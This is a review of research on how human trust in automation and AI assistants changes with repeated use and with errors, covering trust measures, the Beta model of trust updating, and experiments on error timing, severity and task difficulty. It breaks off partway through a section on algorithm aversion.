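# How human trust in an AI assistant changes with repeated use and errors

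## What trust in an AI assistant means and how its changes are measured

Trust in automation is a subject in psychology and human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers examine when people hand a task to a machine, how closely they watch it afterwards, and what they do once it makes a mistake. Early experiments, in the late 1980s and 1990s, used simulated industrial plants with automatic controllers. The same questions now arise with AI assistants, both chatbots built on large language models and AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps and run commands or change files along the way.

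Some coding agents ask for approval before running each command, which is known as a permission prompt. A software developer who starts using one might read every command before approving it in the first week, but approve commands in the tenth week while reading almost none. After several hundred harmless commands, the developer may have come to believe that the agent will do no damage. Or their belief may not have changed, and they may have less time or be tired of the prompts. A change in belief could also combine with time pressure or fatigue, and the list of approvals looks the same in every case. Whether reading fewer commands is a mistake depends on how often the agent's commands are wrong and how much harm a wrong one would do.

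### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Most later work starts from this definition. Trust requires both uncertainty and vulnerability. For example, a developer who runs a coding agent on a throwaway copy of the code has nothing to lose, so approving its commands there takes no trust.

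Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting an answer, delegating a task or skipping a check. Other definitions do not separate trust from reliance. When Lee and See wrote, the most widely used definition of trust was a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and a few authors equated trust with the risky act itself. Lee and See objected that this confuses trust with other influences on behaviour, such as workload and self-confidence. They instead used a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the action. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. The developer's new habit could come from new beliefs about the agent, or from a busier schedule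 with no change in beliefs.

Lee and See plot trust against what the system can do. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

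A single overall level of trust can hide a mismatch between trust and reliability on a particular task. Suppose an agent gets one test command in a thousand wrong, but one database change in twenty. A developer who has watched it run tests for weeks, and trusts it just as much with the database, overtrusts it on database changes. Lee and See use "specificity" for how far a person distinguishes between a system's functions, and between different times, when trusting it. Calibrated trust therefore means trust that matches the system's reliability on the task at hand. Checking is still needed, because a rare error can still be ruinous. Researchers call it complacency when people check less than the error rate and the stakes warrant.

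Calibration is hard to measure because people rate trust on a scale of, say, one to seven, while a system's reliability is a percentage, and nobody knows how to convert one to the other. An experiment can show how much trust rises when a system improves, but it can seldom show whether one person's rating of five is correct. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty measures, describes one scale that comes closer. It asks people what percentage of the time a robot will behave in a given way, so the answer is in the same unit as the error rate.

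### Visible and silent errors

Trust can follow reliability only if the user finds out about errors. A visible error is one that the user notices or that the system or a test reports, such as a program crash or a dead link. A silent error produces no signal, so the user finds it only by checking. Examples include a plausible but wrong date in a summary and a command that deletes a backup without any warning.

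Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how feedback affects people's trust in a chatbot. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The chatbot was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people went along with the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and with the unreliable one 21% of the time. When they did not reveal it, the figures were 38% and 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no difference. The unreliable chatbot was wrong equally often with and without feedback, but people did not learn from its mistakes unless they were shown the correct answers.

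Outside the laboratory, whether an error is visible or silent depends on the user as much as on the error itself. A developer who runs the tests sees a bug that a colleague who skips them will miss. So when the developer in the example stops reading commands, some errors that would have been visible become silent, and the developer loses evidence that could have corrected their trust.

### Learned trust and its path over time

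Experience is only one source of trust. *Trust in Automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust comes from the person, including their personality, age and culture. Situational trust comes from the circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task and the operator's workload. Learned trust comes from what the person has heard about the system beforehand and how it behaves in use. Repeated use and errors act on learned trust, which is the subject of the rest of this report.

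People's general readiness to trust machines still affects their trust in a particular system after they have used it. In *Toward Quantifying Trust Dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) gave 75 people a memory task with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After 40 rounds, each extra percentage point of reliability was associated with about 1.3 more points of trust on a scale from 0 to 100. Each extra point on a survey of general readiness to trust machines, taken before the task, was associated with about 0.45 more points of trust. Comparing two users at one moment therefore mixes the effects of their experience with those of their prior readiness to trust. Following one user over time avoids much of this problem.

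Most studies measure trust once, usually with a questionnaire at the end. Yang and colleagues call this the snapshot view and object that two people can give the same rating while one person's trust is rising and the other's is falling. Only a series of ratings from each person, called a trust trajectory, can show the difference. In their experiment, participants rated their trust after every round, and the researchers subtracted each rating from the next. This gave 39 adjustments per person, each tied to a known success or failure of the aid. Another reason to ask often is that people who rate their trust after a task may misremember it or let the final outcome influence their answer, as *An EEG-Based Non-Linear State-Space Model for Trust Inference* (2026) points out.

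Asking people repeatedly about their trust interrupts their work, and Kohn and colleagues warn that the interruptions can change the task itself. Researchers can instead track trust over time through behaviour. In *Who Is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) had 148 people play 20 rounds of an investment game with each of six partners, some presented as human and some as AI, and treated the decision to invest in each round as the sign of trust.

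"Repeated" use can also span very different lengths of time. Yang and colleagues' laboratory participants finished all 40 rounds in about nine minutes on average. Longer studies are rarer. One experiment in *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, ran for four sessions over two weeks, which is still much shorter than the developer's ten weeks.

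### The measures

Researchers most often measure trust with questionnaires. The most cited established questionnaire is a 12-item checklist from 2000, with statements such as "I am wary" of the system or that it "has integrity". Kohn and colleagues note that later work found it less sensitive than other scales and biased towards positive answers. They also found that researchers most often write their own questions instead of using an established scale, frequently a single question such as "how much do you trust this system?"

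An advantage of using a single question is that people can answer it dozens of times. Yang and colleagues used a slider running from no trust at all to complete trust, and gave two longer questionnaires at the end. In the group whose aid was right 80% of the time, trust averaged 73.8 on the slider after the last round. Shortly afterwards, the same people averaged 54.1 on the 12-item checklist and 55.9 on the other questionnaire. The questionnaire scores were probably lower because items on deceit or on coping with unfamiliar situations bring out doubts that a single slider does not. A real drop of about twenty points in so short a time is unlikely. Trust levels from studies that use different scales are therefore hard to compare, and changes on the same scale are safer to interpret.

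The basic behavioural measure is the agreement rate, which is how often the user's final answer matches the system's. It overstates the system's influence, because users often reach the same answer on their own. Suppose a user's final answers match an assistant's on 80 questions out of 100, but the user had already chosen the same answer on 70 of them before seeing its advice. The user switched to the assistant's answer on 10 of the other 30. The agreement rate is 80%, but the switching rate, which counts only the initial disagreements, is 33%. To compute the switching rate, researchers must have the user answer once before the advice appears, as Yang and colleagues did, but few people use a chatbot that way.

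For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A developer guesses that a job will take 10 hours. The assistant estimates 20, and the developer settles on 13. The weight of advice is (13 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives 0, moving halfway towards it gives 0.5, and adopting it gives 1. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the case is excluded.

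*In Human–Machine Trust, Humans Rely on a Simple Averaging Strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies of this kind typically find a mean weight on advice of about 0.3, so people favour their own judgement. The mean doesn't show whether people compromise, because someone who ignores the advice seven times in ten and adopts it completely the other three also scores 0.3. Earlier researchers had found values clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1. Love and colleagues gave 89 people enough near-identical judgements of colour proportions to analyse each person separately, but found that simple averaging was the most common strategy. When trust is tracked over time, a slow rise from 0.3 to 0.6 could mean that the user is gradually giving the advice more weight or is more often copying it without thinking.

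None of these measures fits the developer well, who gives no estimate and has no first answer to switch from. The remaining measure is how often users check the assistant's answers. In experiments, researchers let participants verify the system's advice and sometimes make this harder, for example with a 30-second delay, to imitate the effort that checking takes in real work. In ordinary use, researchers have to look for signs of checking in records. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) classified users' replies in 98,007 real chatbot conversations. When users responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of their replies asked the chatbot to support it or disputed it. This figure misses checking done outside the chat, since a person who looked up the claim in another tab and then carried on chatting counts as having accepted it. Biswas and Lin say that their labels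 describe visible acts and cannot show with certainty how much users privately trust the chatbot.

### When attitude and behaviour part

Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, but only loosely. *A Review of Mathematical Models of Human Trust in Automation* (2023) reports that the strength of this link varies widely, and that workload, risk and the surroundings also influence whether people use a system. In the Eindhoven thesis, trust and reliance changed in different ways over repeated sessions.

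Reliance can change while trust stays the same. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions put to chatbots, describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a case-by-case judgement. It cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. A busy user may also let a system run without intervening because they have no attention to spare, and Kohn and colleagues warn researchers against reading such behaviour as high trust. The developer could have stopped reading by week ten and still give the agent the same trust rating as in week one.

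People also rely on systems they distrust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained of AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They turned to it more easily than to a human expert because the social barriers were lower. This is direct evidence that reliance can differ from trust, though it is self-reported.

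Time pressure can also make people rely more on an assistant's advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment in which participants made estimates from pathology images with AI advice, the average weight on the advice rose slightly, from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it. Participants' confidence in their own estimates barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5, but this doesn't measure their trust in the AI. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people in a hurry followed wrong advice more often when it appeared before they had made their own decision. Together the two experiments make it plausible that a user who distrusts an assistant will accept its output near a deadline, but neither provides the trust ratings needed to prove it.

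Some researchers respond by measuring only behaviour. Love and colleagues do so because, they argue, a radiographer's diagnosis matters more than what the radiographer says about the software. That is right for the patient, but identical behaviour can come from opposite attitudes, and anyone who wants to change the behaviour needs to know which attitude is behind it. A developer who stopped reading an agent's commands out of overtrust might start again after seeing the agent's past mistakes. A developer who stopped for lack of time already doubts the agent, and needs fewer prompts or more hours. To tell these cases apart, researchers need repeated trust ratings as well as a record of the developer's checks. To judge whether either developer has gone wrong, they also need a count of the agent's errors, including the silent ones.

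## How each success or failure changes trust

### The simulated milk plant

The first researchers to follow trust from one trial to the next used a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray ran their experiments in the 1980s but published them in 1996, after Moray and his doctoral student John Lee had published theirs in 1992 and 1994. Jieun Lee rebuilt Muir's plant and describes it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk collects in a vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius is pasteurised. Colder milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the vat, and can set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

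In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, as Yang and colleagues describe it, operators ran two pumps and a heater, each with a manual and an automatic setting. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, the pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

Trust recovered slowly after a fault. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of a fault spread over several trials. According to Jieun Lee's review, trust could start to rise again while a fault continued, but it did not return to its earlier level. In some driving studies cited in the same review, however, trust recovered fully after the automation had worked well for a while.

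Lee and Moray summarised the trust ratings in an equation in which trust after a trial depended on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. They also compared trust with the operators' confidence in their own manual control. Operators tended to use the automatic controllers when trust exceeded self-confidence, and to take over by hand when self-confidence was higher. In Lee's dissertation, trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing preference together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers.

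Muir studied which faults affect trust. In her plant, the pump could follow its setting exactly, run 10% too fast, or vary at random around the setting. The display could misreport the flow in similar ways. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that did not harm the plant's overall performance.

Jieun Lee's replication did not find this so clearly. A misbehaving pump made no significant overall difference to trust. Only a randomly wrong display lowered it significantly, to an average of 74.9 out of 100, compared with 83.0 for an accurate display. The journal version, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), also failed to reproduce Muir and Moray's account of what trust is built on at each stage. The analysis covered only nine students, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the interviews suggest another reason.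 Some participants could not identify the errors, and even those who knew that something was wrong could not tell a faulty pump from a faulty display, so they had little reason to lose trust in the pump.

### Failures, successes and the user's own answer

Two faults in 60 trials are too few to show how people react to a system that fails regularly. In the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, the least reliable aid was wrong 12 times in 40 rounds. In each round, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final choice was correct. Because there were only two pictures, this feedback also revealed every error the aid made.

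The average change in trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, depended on the participant's answers as well as on the aid's:

| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

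Comparing rows in which the participant's two answers are the same isolates the effect of the aid. When both answers were right, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 points and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7. When both were wrong, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.6 points and a wrong one lowered it by 4.2. A failure therefore changed trust roughly three times as much as a success.

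The other differences in the table are harder to justify. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if it led the participant to abandon a correct answer, but by 3.7 if the participant ignored it, even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, meaning that people judge advice partly by how things turned out. A developer who catches a bad command before running it may likewise forgive the agent more readily than one who runs the same command and has to restore the deleted files. Participants also gave the aid more credit for a correct recommendation when their own first answer had been wrong and they had needed the help.

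Yang and colleagues found no sign that people with a less reliable aid reacted differently to each failure or success. Their trust ended lower because they experienced more failures, and the small changes in trust added up.

The group lists three patterns from this experiment and earlier ones. A trust rating stays close to the one before it ("continuity"), failures change trust more than successes do ("negativity bias"), and trust settles as a person gains experience with the same system ("stabilization").

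### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model with all of these properties. It keeps two running totals for each user. One, *a*, stands for good experience and the other, *b*, for bad experience. Both start above zero, because people bring expectations from other machines. Each success adds a fixed amount *s* to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount *f* to *b*:

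after a success: a → a + s, and b stays the same

after a failure: b → b + f, and a stays the same

predicted trust = a ÷ (a + b)

The name comes from the Beta distribution, a family of probability curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The model treats a user's trust rating as a draw from the curve with parameters *a* and *b*, whose average is a ÷ (a + b). As the totals grow, the curve narrows. The model describes each person with only four numbers: the two starting totals and the two step sizes. When Guo and Yang estimated these numbers from real ratings, *f* was larger than *s* for most people.

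For example, a user with *a* = 3, *b* = 2, *s* = 1 and *f* = 4 starts with trust of 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. After 20 successes, *a* is 23 and trust is 23 ÷ 25 = 0.92. One failure then raises *b* from 2 to 6, and trust drops to 23 ÷ 29 = 0.79. The user needs 46 more successes to get back to 0.92, since (23 + 46) ÷ (29 + 46) = 0.92, which is more than twice the 20 it took to reach that level the first time.

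Trust stabilizes because the totals grow. At the beginning, the same failure would have lowered trust from 0.60 to 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33, a loss of 0.27. The loss is 0.13 after 20 successes and less than 0.04 after 100.

The model also shows that "negativity bias" is partly a misnomer. If this user gave failures and successes equal weight, with both *s* and *f* equal to 1, then after the 20 successes, one more success would raise trust by 0.003 and a failure would lower it by 0.035. Someone who already expects a system to work learns almost nothing from another success. With equal weights, a failure moves trust further than a success whenever trust is above one half. So a steep fall after a rare fault, like the one in the milk plant, does not by itself show that people are unfair to machines. The estimates of *f* and *s* are better evidence because they separate the weight a person gives to failures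 from how surprising those failures are.

If the system's reliability is a constant *r*, trust approaches a fixed value in the long run:

long-run trust = r·s ÷ (r·s + (1 − r)·f)

If successes and failures have equal weight, trust settles at *r*. If *f* = 4 and *s* = 1, and the system is right 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69. The more heavily a person weighs failures, the lower their trust settles for the same performance. A trust rating is not an estimate of reliability, so 0.69 is not necessarily too low. The starting totals don't affect the result, so a sceptic and an enthusiast with the same *s* and *f* should end up at the same level.

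Guo and Yang tested the Beta model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones for 100 trials while looking for threats in the drones' pictures, with help from an imperfect detector. They predicted each person's remaining trust ratings from the first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that, and data from the other 38 people. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for Optimo, another probabilistic model. Guo and Yang had removed the behavioural data from those two models so that all three used the same record of successes and failures, so the comparison did not test the full versions of the other two. The Beta model also depends on regular new ratings, and its error rose to 0.085 when it received one only every 25 trials.

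### What the model leaves out

In the Beta model, trust depends only on the number of successes and failures, not their order. If the user in the example meets the failure first and the 20 successes afterwards, trust falls to 0.33 and then climbs to 23 ÷ 29 = 0.79, the same value it reaches when the failure comes last. The model therefore cannot produce a lasting first impression.

It also responds too slowly to change, because it assumes that the system's ability stays constant. Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 tasks without a visible error, and an update then makes it fail half the time. With the same starting totals and weights, the user's predicted trust would take about 670 more tasks to fall to 0.50, but few developers would take that long to lose trust.

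The obvious remedy is to make old events count for less. If both totals shrink by a tenth before each new event, the user who meets 20 successes and then a failure ends at 0.66, while the user who meets the failure first ends at 0.93. Order now matters, but recent events count more than early ones. An early failure would do lasting damage only if early events counted more, for example because the user makes up their mind in the first week and pays less attention afterwards. Experiments can distinguish these possibilities by varying when an error occurs.

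A smaller mismatch with the milk plant results is that a failure in the model has its whole effect on trust at once, whereas Lee found that the effects of a fault spread over several trials. Perhaps operators needed a few trials to work out what had gone wrong. Similarly, an assistant's user might lose a little trust when a program crashes, and a lot more an hour later when they find that the assistant's code caused the crash.

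### People who do not follow the model

The average user fits the model reasonably well, but some individuals do not. Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants by how far their ratings strayed from the model's predictions and how high their trust was overall, and found three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" updated their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" had trust that swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout.

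The same groups appeared in a larger experiment with a similar drone task, in which 130 people each completed 100 trials with a detector that was right between 62% and 70% of the time. In *Associations between Trust Dynamics and Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang counted 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. "Bayesian" here means little more than that the Beta model fits the person well, and "oscillator" means that it fits badly. If someone judged the detector almost entirely by its last few answers, their trust would also swing widely, but they could be following a consistent rule. Other researchers sorted people by different features and found two groups instead of three.

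The disbelievers may have been right to distrust the detector. In the 62% condition, only eight of its 44 alarms were real, and previous research had estimated that such an aid starts to help at about 70% reliability. It was therefore sensible to check the pictures, and *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) reports that disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without doing so.

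A survey before the task measured 28 personal characteristics, seven of which differed between the groups. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automated systems. Oscillators were more extraverted, reported more positive moods, and scored higher on intellect and on "masculinity", here a measure of cultural values. The differences in extraversion and neuroticism only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and with 28 comparisons, one or two should reach it by chance.

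Using the seven characteristics, Chung and Yang built a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. It assigned people to the right type with 70% accuracy. Labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have been just as accurate, since 91 of the 130 people were of that type. To be useful, the tree would have to identify disbelievers and oscillators, and its overall accuracy does not show how well it does that. For now, a few weeks of a user's own ratings are probably a better guide to their type than a personality survey.

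### When the feedback comes a day later

In all these drone and memory experiments, participants learned the right answer within seconds, but users of AI assistants often learn it much later, if at all. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this situation. In the study, 53 people searched images for soldiers in five sessions, with two days between sessions. In each session, they judged 30 images, saw an AI's recommendation for each one and made a final decision. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 at the start and after every ten images.

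Participants received feedback the next day. Everyone learned how their performance ranked among the participants, and the control group learned nothing else. One group also received their own scores, the AI's score and the score of the final decisions. Another also saw six of the previous day's images with the correct answers and the AI's explanation. During a session, then, the only hint of a possible error was that the AI disagreed with the participant, who could not be sure which of them was wrong.

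Fer and colleagues trained several statistical models to predict the trust ratings. The best, again a decision tree, explained about 65% of the variation. This rose to about 70% when they replaced most of the latest values with cumulative totals of past feedback, disagreements and agreements. The improvement fits the idea behind the Beta model, that people carry a running total of their experience. But the participant's initial trust rating and identity contributed more to the predictions. Without the initial rating, the share explained fell from 70% to 52%, and without the identity it fell to 61%. Removing any other variable lowered it by little more than two percentage points.

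With delayed feedback, people's trust mostly stayed near where it started. In the Beta model, the starting point should matter less as evidence accumulates, but five sessions with sparse, late evidence may not be enough. The 70% result is also narrower than it seems, because the tree predicted further ratings from people already in its training data, which is easier than predicting a newcomer's. Fer and colleagues also left the first session out of the training data because trust varied so much in it, so their model describes people after the most changeable period.

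### Errors that the user never notices

Guo and Yang assume that the user knows the outcome as soon as a task is finished, but their own example shows how easily this assumption fails. A home robot reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment that the doctor has moved, because the robot has not updated the calendar. The reminder looks like a success until the person arrives at the doctor's office. If nobody ever discovers an error, it is permanently counted as a good experience.

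The share of errors a user notices makes a large difference to where trust settles. If the earlier user with f = 4 and s = 1 works with an agent that is right 90% of the time and notices every error, trust settles at 0.69. If they notice half of the errors, the agent appears to be right 95% of the time and trust settles at 0.83. If they notice one error in five, trust settles at 0.92. Errors that the user never sees don't lower trust, however heavily the user weighs failures. In the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, the participants who never saw the correct answers were an extreme case.

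Trust in turn affects how many errors a user notices. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored the automation less the more they trusted it, and Lee found that operators more often watched the controllers they distrusted. Each success therefore raises trust a little and makes the user less likely to check, so the next error is more likely to be mistaken for a success. If a user went from catching every error to catching one in five, their trust would drift from 0.69 towards 0.92 even if the agent's error rate stayed the same.

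## Which errors cost the most trust

The Beta model gives every failure the same weight, but a developer will forgive a coding agent more readily for misspelling a comment than for deleting a database. How much trust an error loses may depend on when it happens, how much harm it does, how easy the task looked, and whether the adviser is a machine or a person.

### Timing and severity

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied the timing and severity of mistakes in the same experiment. They showed 364 people 14 images, each with a label from an AI classifier. Participants said whether they agreed with the label and then saw the correct one. Some imagined they were military operators looking for security risks, and the others imagined they were moderating social media for children. The classifier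 either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm about something harmless, on the first image, the last image or a random one. A separate group of 117 people had already judged which mistakes were severe.

Participants rated their trust only once, after the last image. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Type of mistake | On the first image | At a random point | On the last image | No mistake made |
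|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

A severe mistake lowered trust by 0.42 points when it came first and by 0.68 when it came last. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Minor mistakes made no noticeable difference to trust at any point. Nobody in the last column of the table saw a mistake, so the gap of 0.14 between its two groups is probably chance, and differences of that size elsewhere in the table mean little.

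The evidence on timing is weaker than the table suggests. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no mistake, the effects of severity and timing both only just reached statistical significance. They do not list the direct comparison between an early and a late severe mistake among the significant differences. Because all the significant differences came from the military groups, they also conclude that late, severe mistakes do the most damage in military settings. But trust fell in the social media groups too, by 0.55 points compared with 0.85 in the military groups, and each group had only about 23 people. A test found no sign that the combined effect of timing and severity differed between the two settings.

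A single rating at the end also cannot distinguish between two explanations. People may give more weight to recent mistakes, or they may react equally to any severe mistake and then recover over the 13 correct labels that follow an early one. Separating these explanations would require participants to keep rating the classifier while it continued to work after the late mistake. Earlier experiments with robots do not resolve the question either. Freel and colleagues cite one in which failures at the end of a task reduced trust most, and another in which severe errors reduced it more at the beginning.

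### Recovering from a bad first session

*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people through three sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants searched twice for a house to rent. Only one of the 12 houses listed met all the requirements, and finding it earned a 25 pence bonus. Participants could open the details of each house themselves or ask an assistant for a suggestion. Within a session, the assistant was either right both times or wrong both times. Each of the eight groups, of about 25 people, had a different order of right and wrong sessions, covering every possible order.

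Trust could recover from a bad first session. When the assistant was wrong in the first session and right in the next two, trust rose significantly after the second session and again after the third. In the last search, 69% of this group asked the assistant for help, the same share as in the group whose assistant had always been right. They were still somewhat warier of its suggestions, since 72% of those who asked submitted the suggested house, compared with 89% in the other group. The task made recovery easier, because anyone could check a suggestion against the list of requirements. Across all groups, people who asked for help submitted about 62% of the correct suggestions and 15% of the wrong ones.

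Tolmeijer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that first impressions matter. Their main evidence is that people whose assistant was right only in the first session trusted it more, on average over the three sessions, than people whose assistant was right only in the last. This seems to contradict the Beta model, in which order has no effect on where trust ends up. It does not, because the average includes the ratings along the way. Take the user from the earlier example, with *a* = 3, *b* = 2, *s* = 1 and *f* = 4, and count each session as one event:

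| Order of sessions | After the first | After the second | After the third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, bad | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Bad, bad, good | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Both orders end at 0.29, but an early success raises all three ratings, while a late one raises only the last. The model therefore predicts the difference that Tolmeijer and colleagues found. It does worse on the groups with two good sessions, predicting an average of 0.61 if the bad session comes last and 0.40 if it comes first, whereas the experiment found no significant difference between the orders. Real users may recover from a bad start faster than the model predicts, or the groups may have been too small to show the difference.

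A better test would compare people who have had the same experiences in different orders and are about to use the assistant again. The first search of the third session comes close. Of the people who had a good session and then a bad one, 58% asked for help, compared with 65% of those who had the bad session first. If anything, the more recent session mattered more. But the groups were small, and two other groups that had both had two bad sessions differed by 30 points (33% and 63%), so the seven-point gap is not evidence that order mattered.

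Neither experiment therefore gives strong evidence that order itself matters. A clearer problem with simply counting failures is that it ignores severity, but the model could easily account for this by adding more to *b* after a severe mistake than after a minor one.

### Errors on easy tasks

When an assistant fails at a task that users could have done themselves, they will tend to expect it to fail at harder tasks too, as they would with a person. Among people, a mistake on an easy task is a sign of low general ability, because someone who cannot add two small numbers will probably fail at algebra too. A mistake on a harder task is weaker evidence, since someone who fails at algebra may still add well. Applying this reasoning to an assistant is sound only if the assistant finds the same tasks hard as people do.

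The memory experiment by Yang and colleagues offers weak evidence of this effect. Bad advice that ended in a wrong answer reduced trust slightly more when the participant's own first answer had been right, but the difference was only marginally significant.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested the idea directly with school mathematics problems. They measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and the average person 67%, but it was no more likely to fail on problems that people found hard. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved one problem, learned whether it had solved a different one, and revised their estimate. Another group did the same for a randomly chosen person.

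Failures on easier problems lowered the estimates more. Based on the published slopes, a failure on a problem that 9% of people get wrong lowered the estimate for ChatGPT by about five percentage points more than a failure on one that 77% get wrong. For a human performer, the difference was about eleven points. Participants thus applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT about half as strongly as they did to people, although a problem's difficulty was uninformative for this model.

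The same reasoning can cause overtrust, because people take an AI's success on a hard task as proof that it can handle easy ones. In a further experiment, participants chose 60 times between a person and an AI to solve a problem, and saw after each choice whether the one they had picked succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, 34% of participants still gave both kinds of problem to the AI when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

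Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a real chatbot that gives advice to parents. They showed 905 current or expecting parents exchanges in which Dewey had misunderstood the question and given a useless answer. A sensible person might have made some of these mistakes but not others. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where in the car to install the seat would be a reasonable mistake, while advice on the best brand of baby food would be an unreasonable one. Trust fell 75% further after unreasonable answers than after reasonable ones, though other parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless.

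A more recent experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch a generative AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, not a significant difference. Failures on simple diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI slightly more. In an exploratory analysis, they also lowered the bids of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only when the tool had failed five times.

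The conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux may come from how easily participants could see the pattern of errors. Anthis and colleagues presented the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could notice that the tool failed at one end of the range. Someone who has learned that a tool fails on simple diagrams has no reason to expect it to fail on complex ones. They might bid less for the simple diagrams and more for the complex ones, and averaging all the bids would hide the difference. Dreyfuss and Raux revealed a single result, so participants had to guess the rest. If this explanation is right, a surprising failure damages trust most when the user doesn't yet know where the system is weak.

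### Machine advisers and human advisers

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In their first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. Some first made 15 practice forecasts of their own, some watched a statistical model make 15, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to ten dollars.

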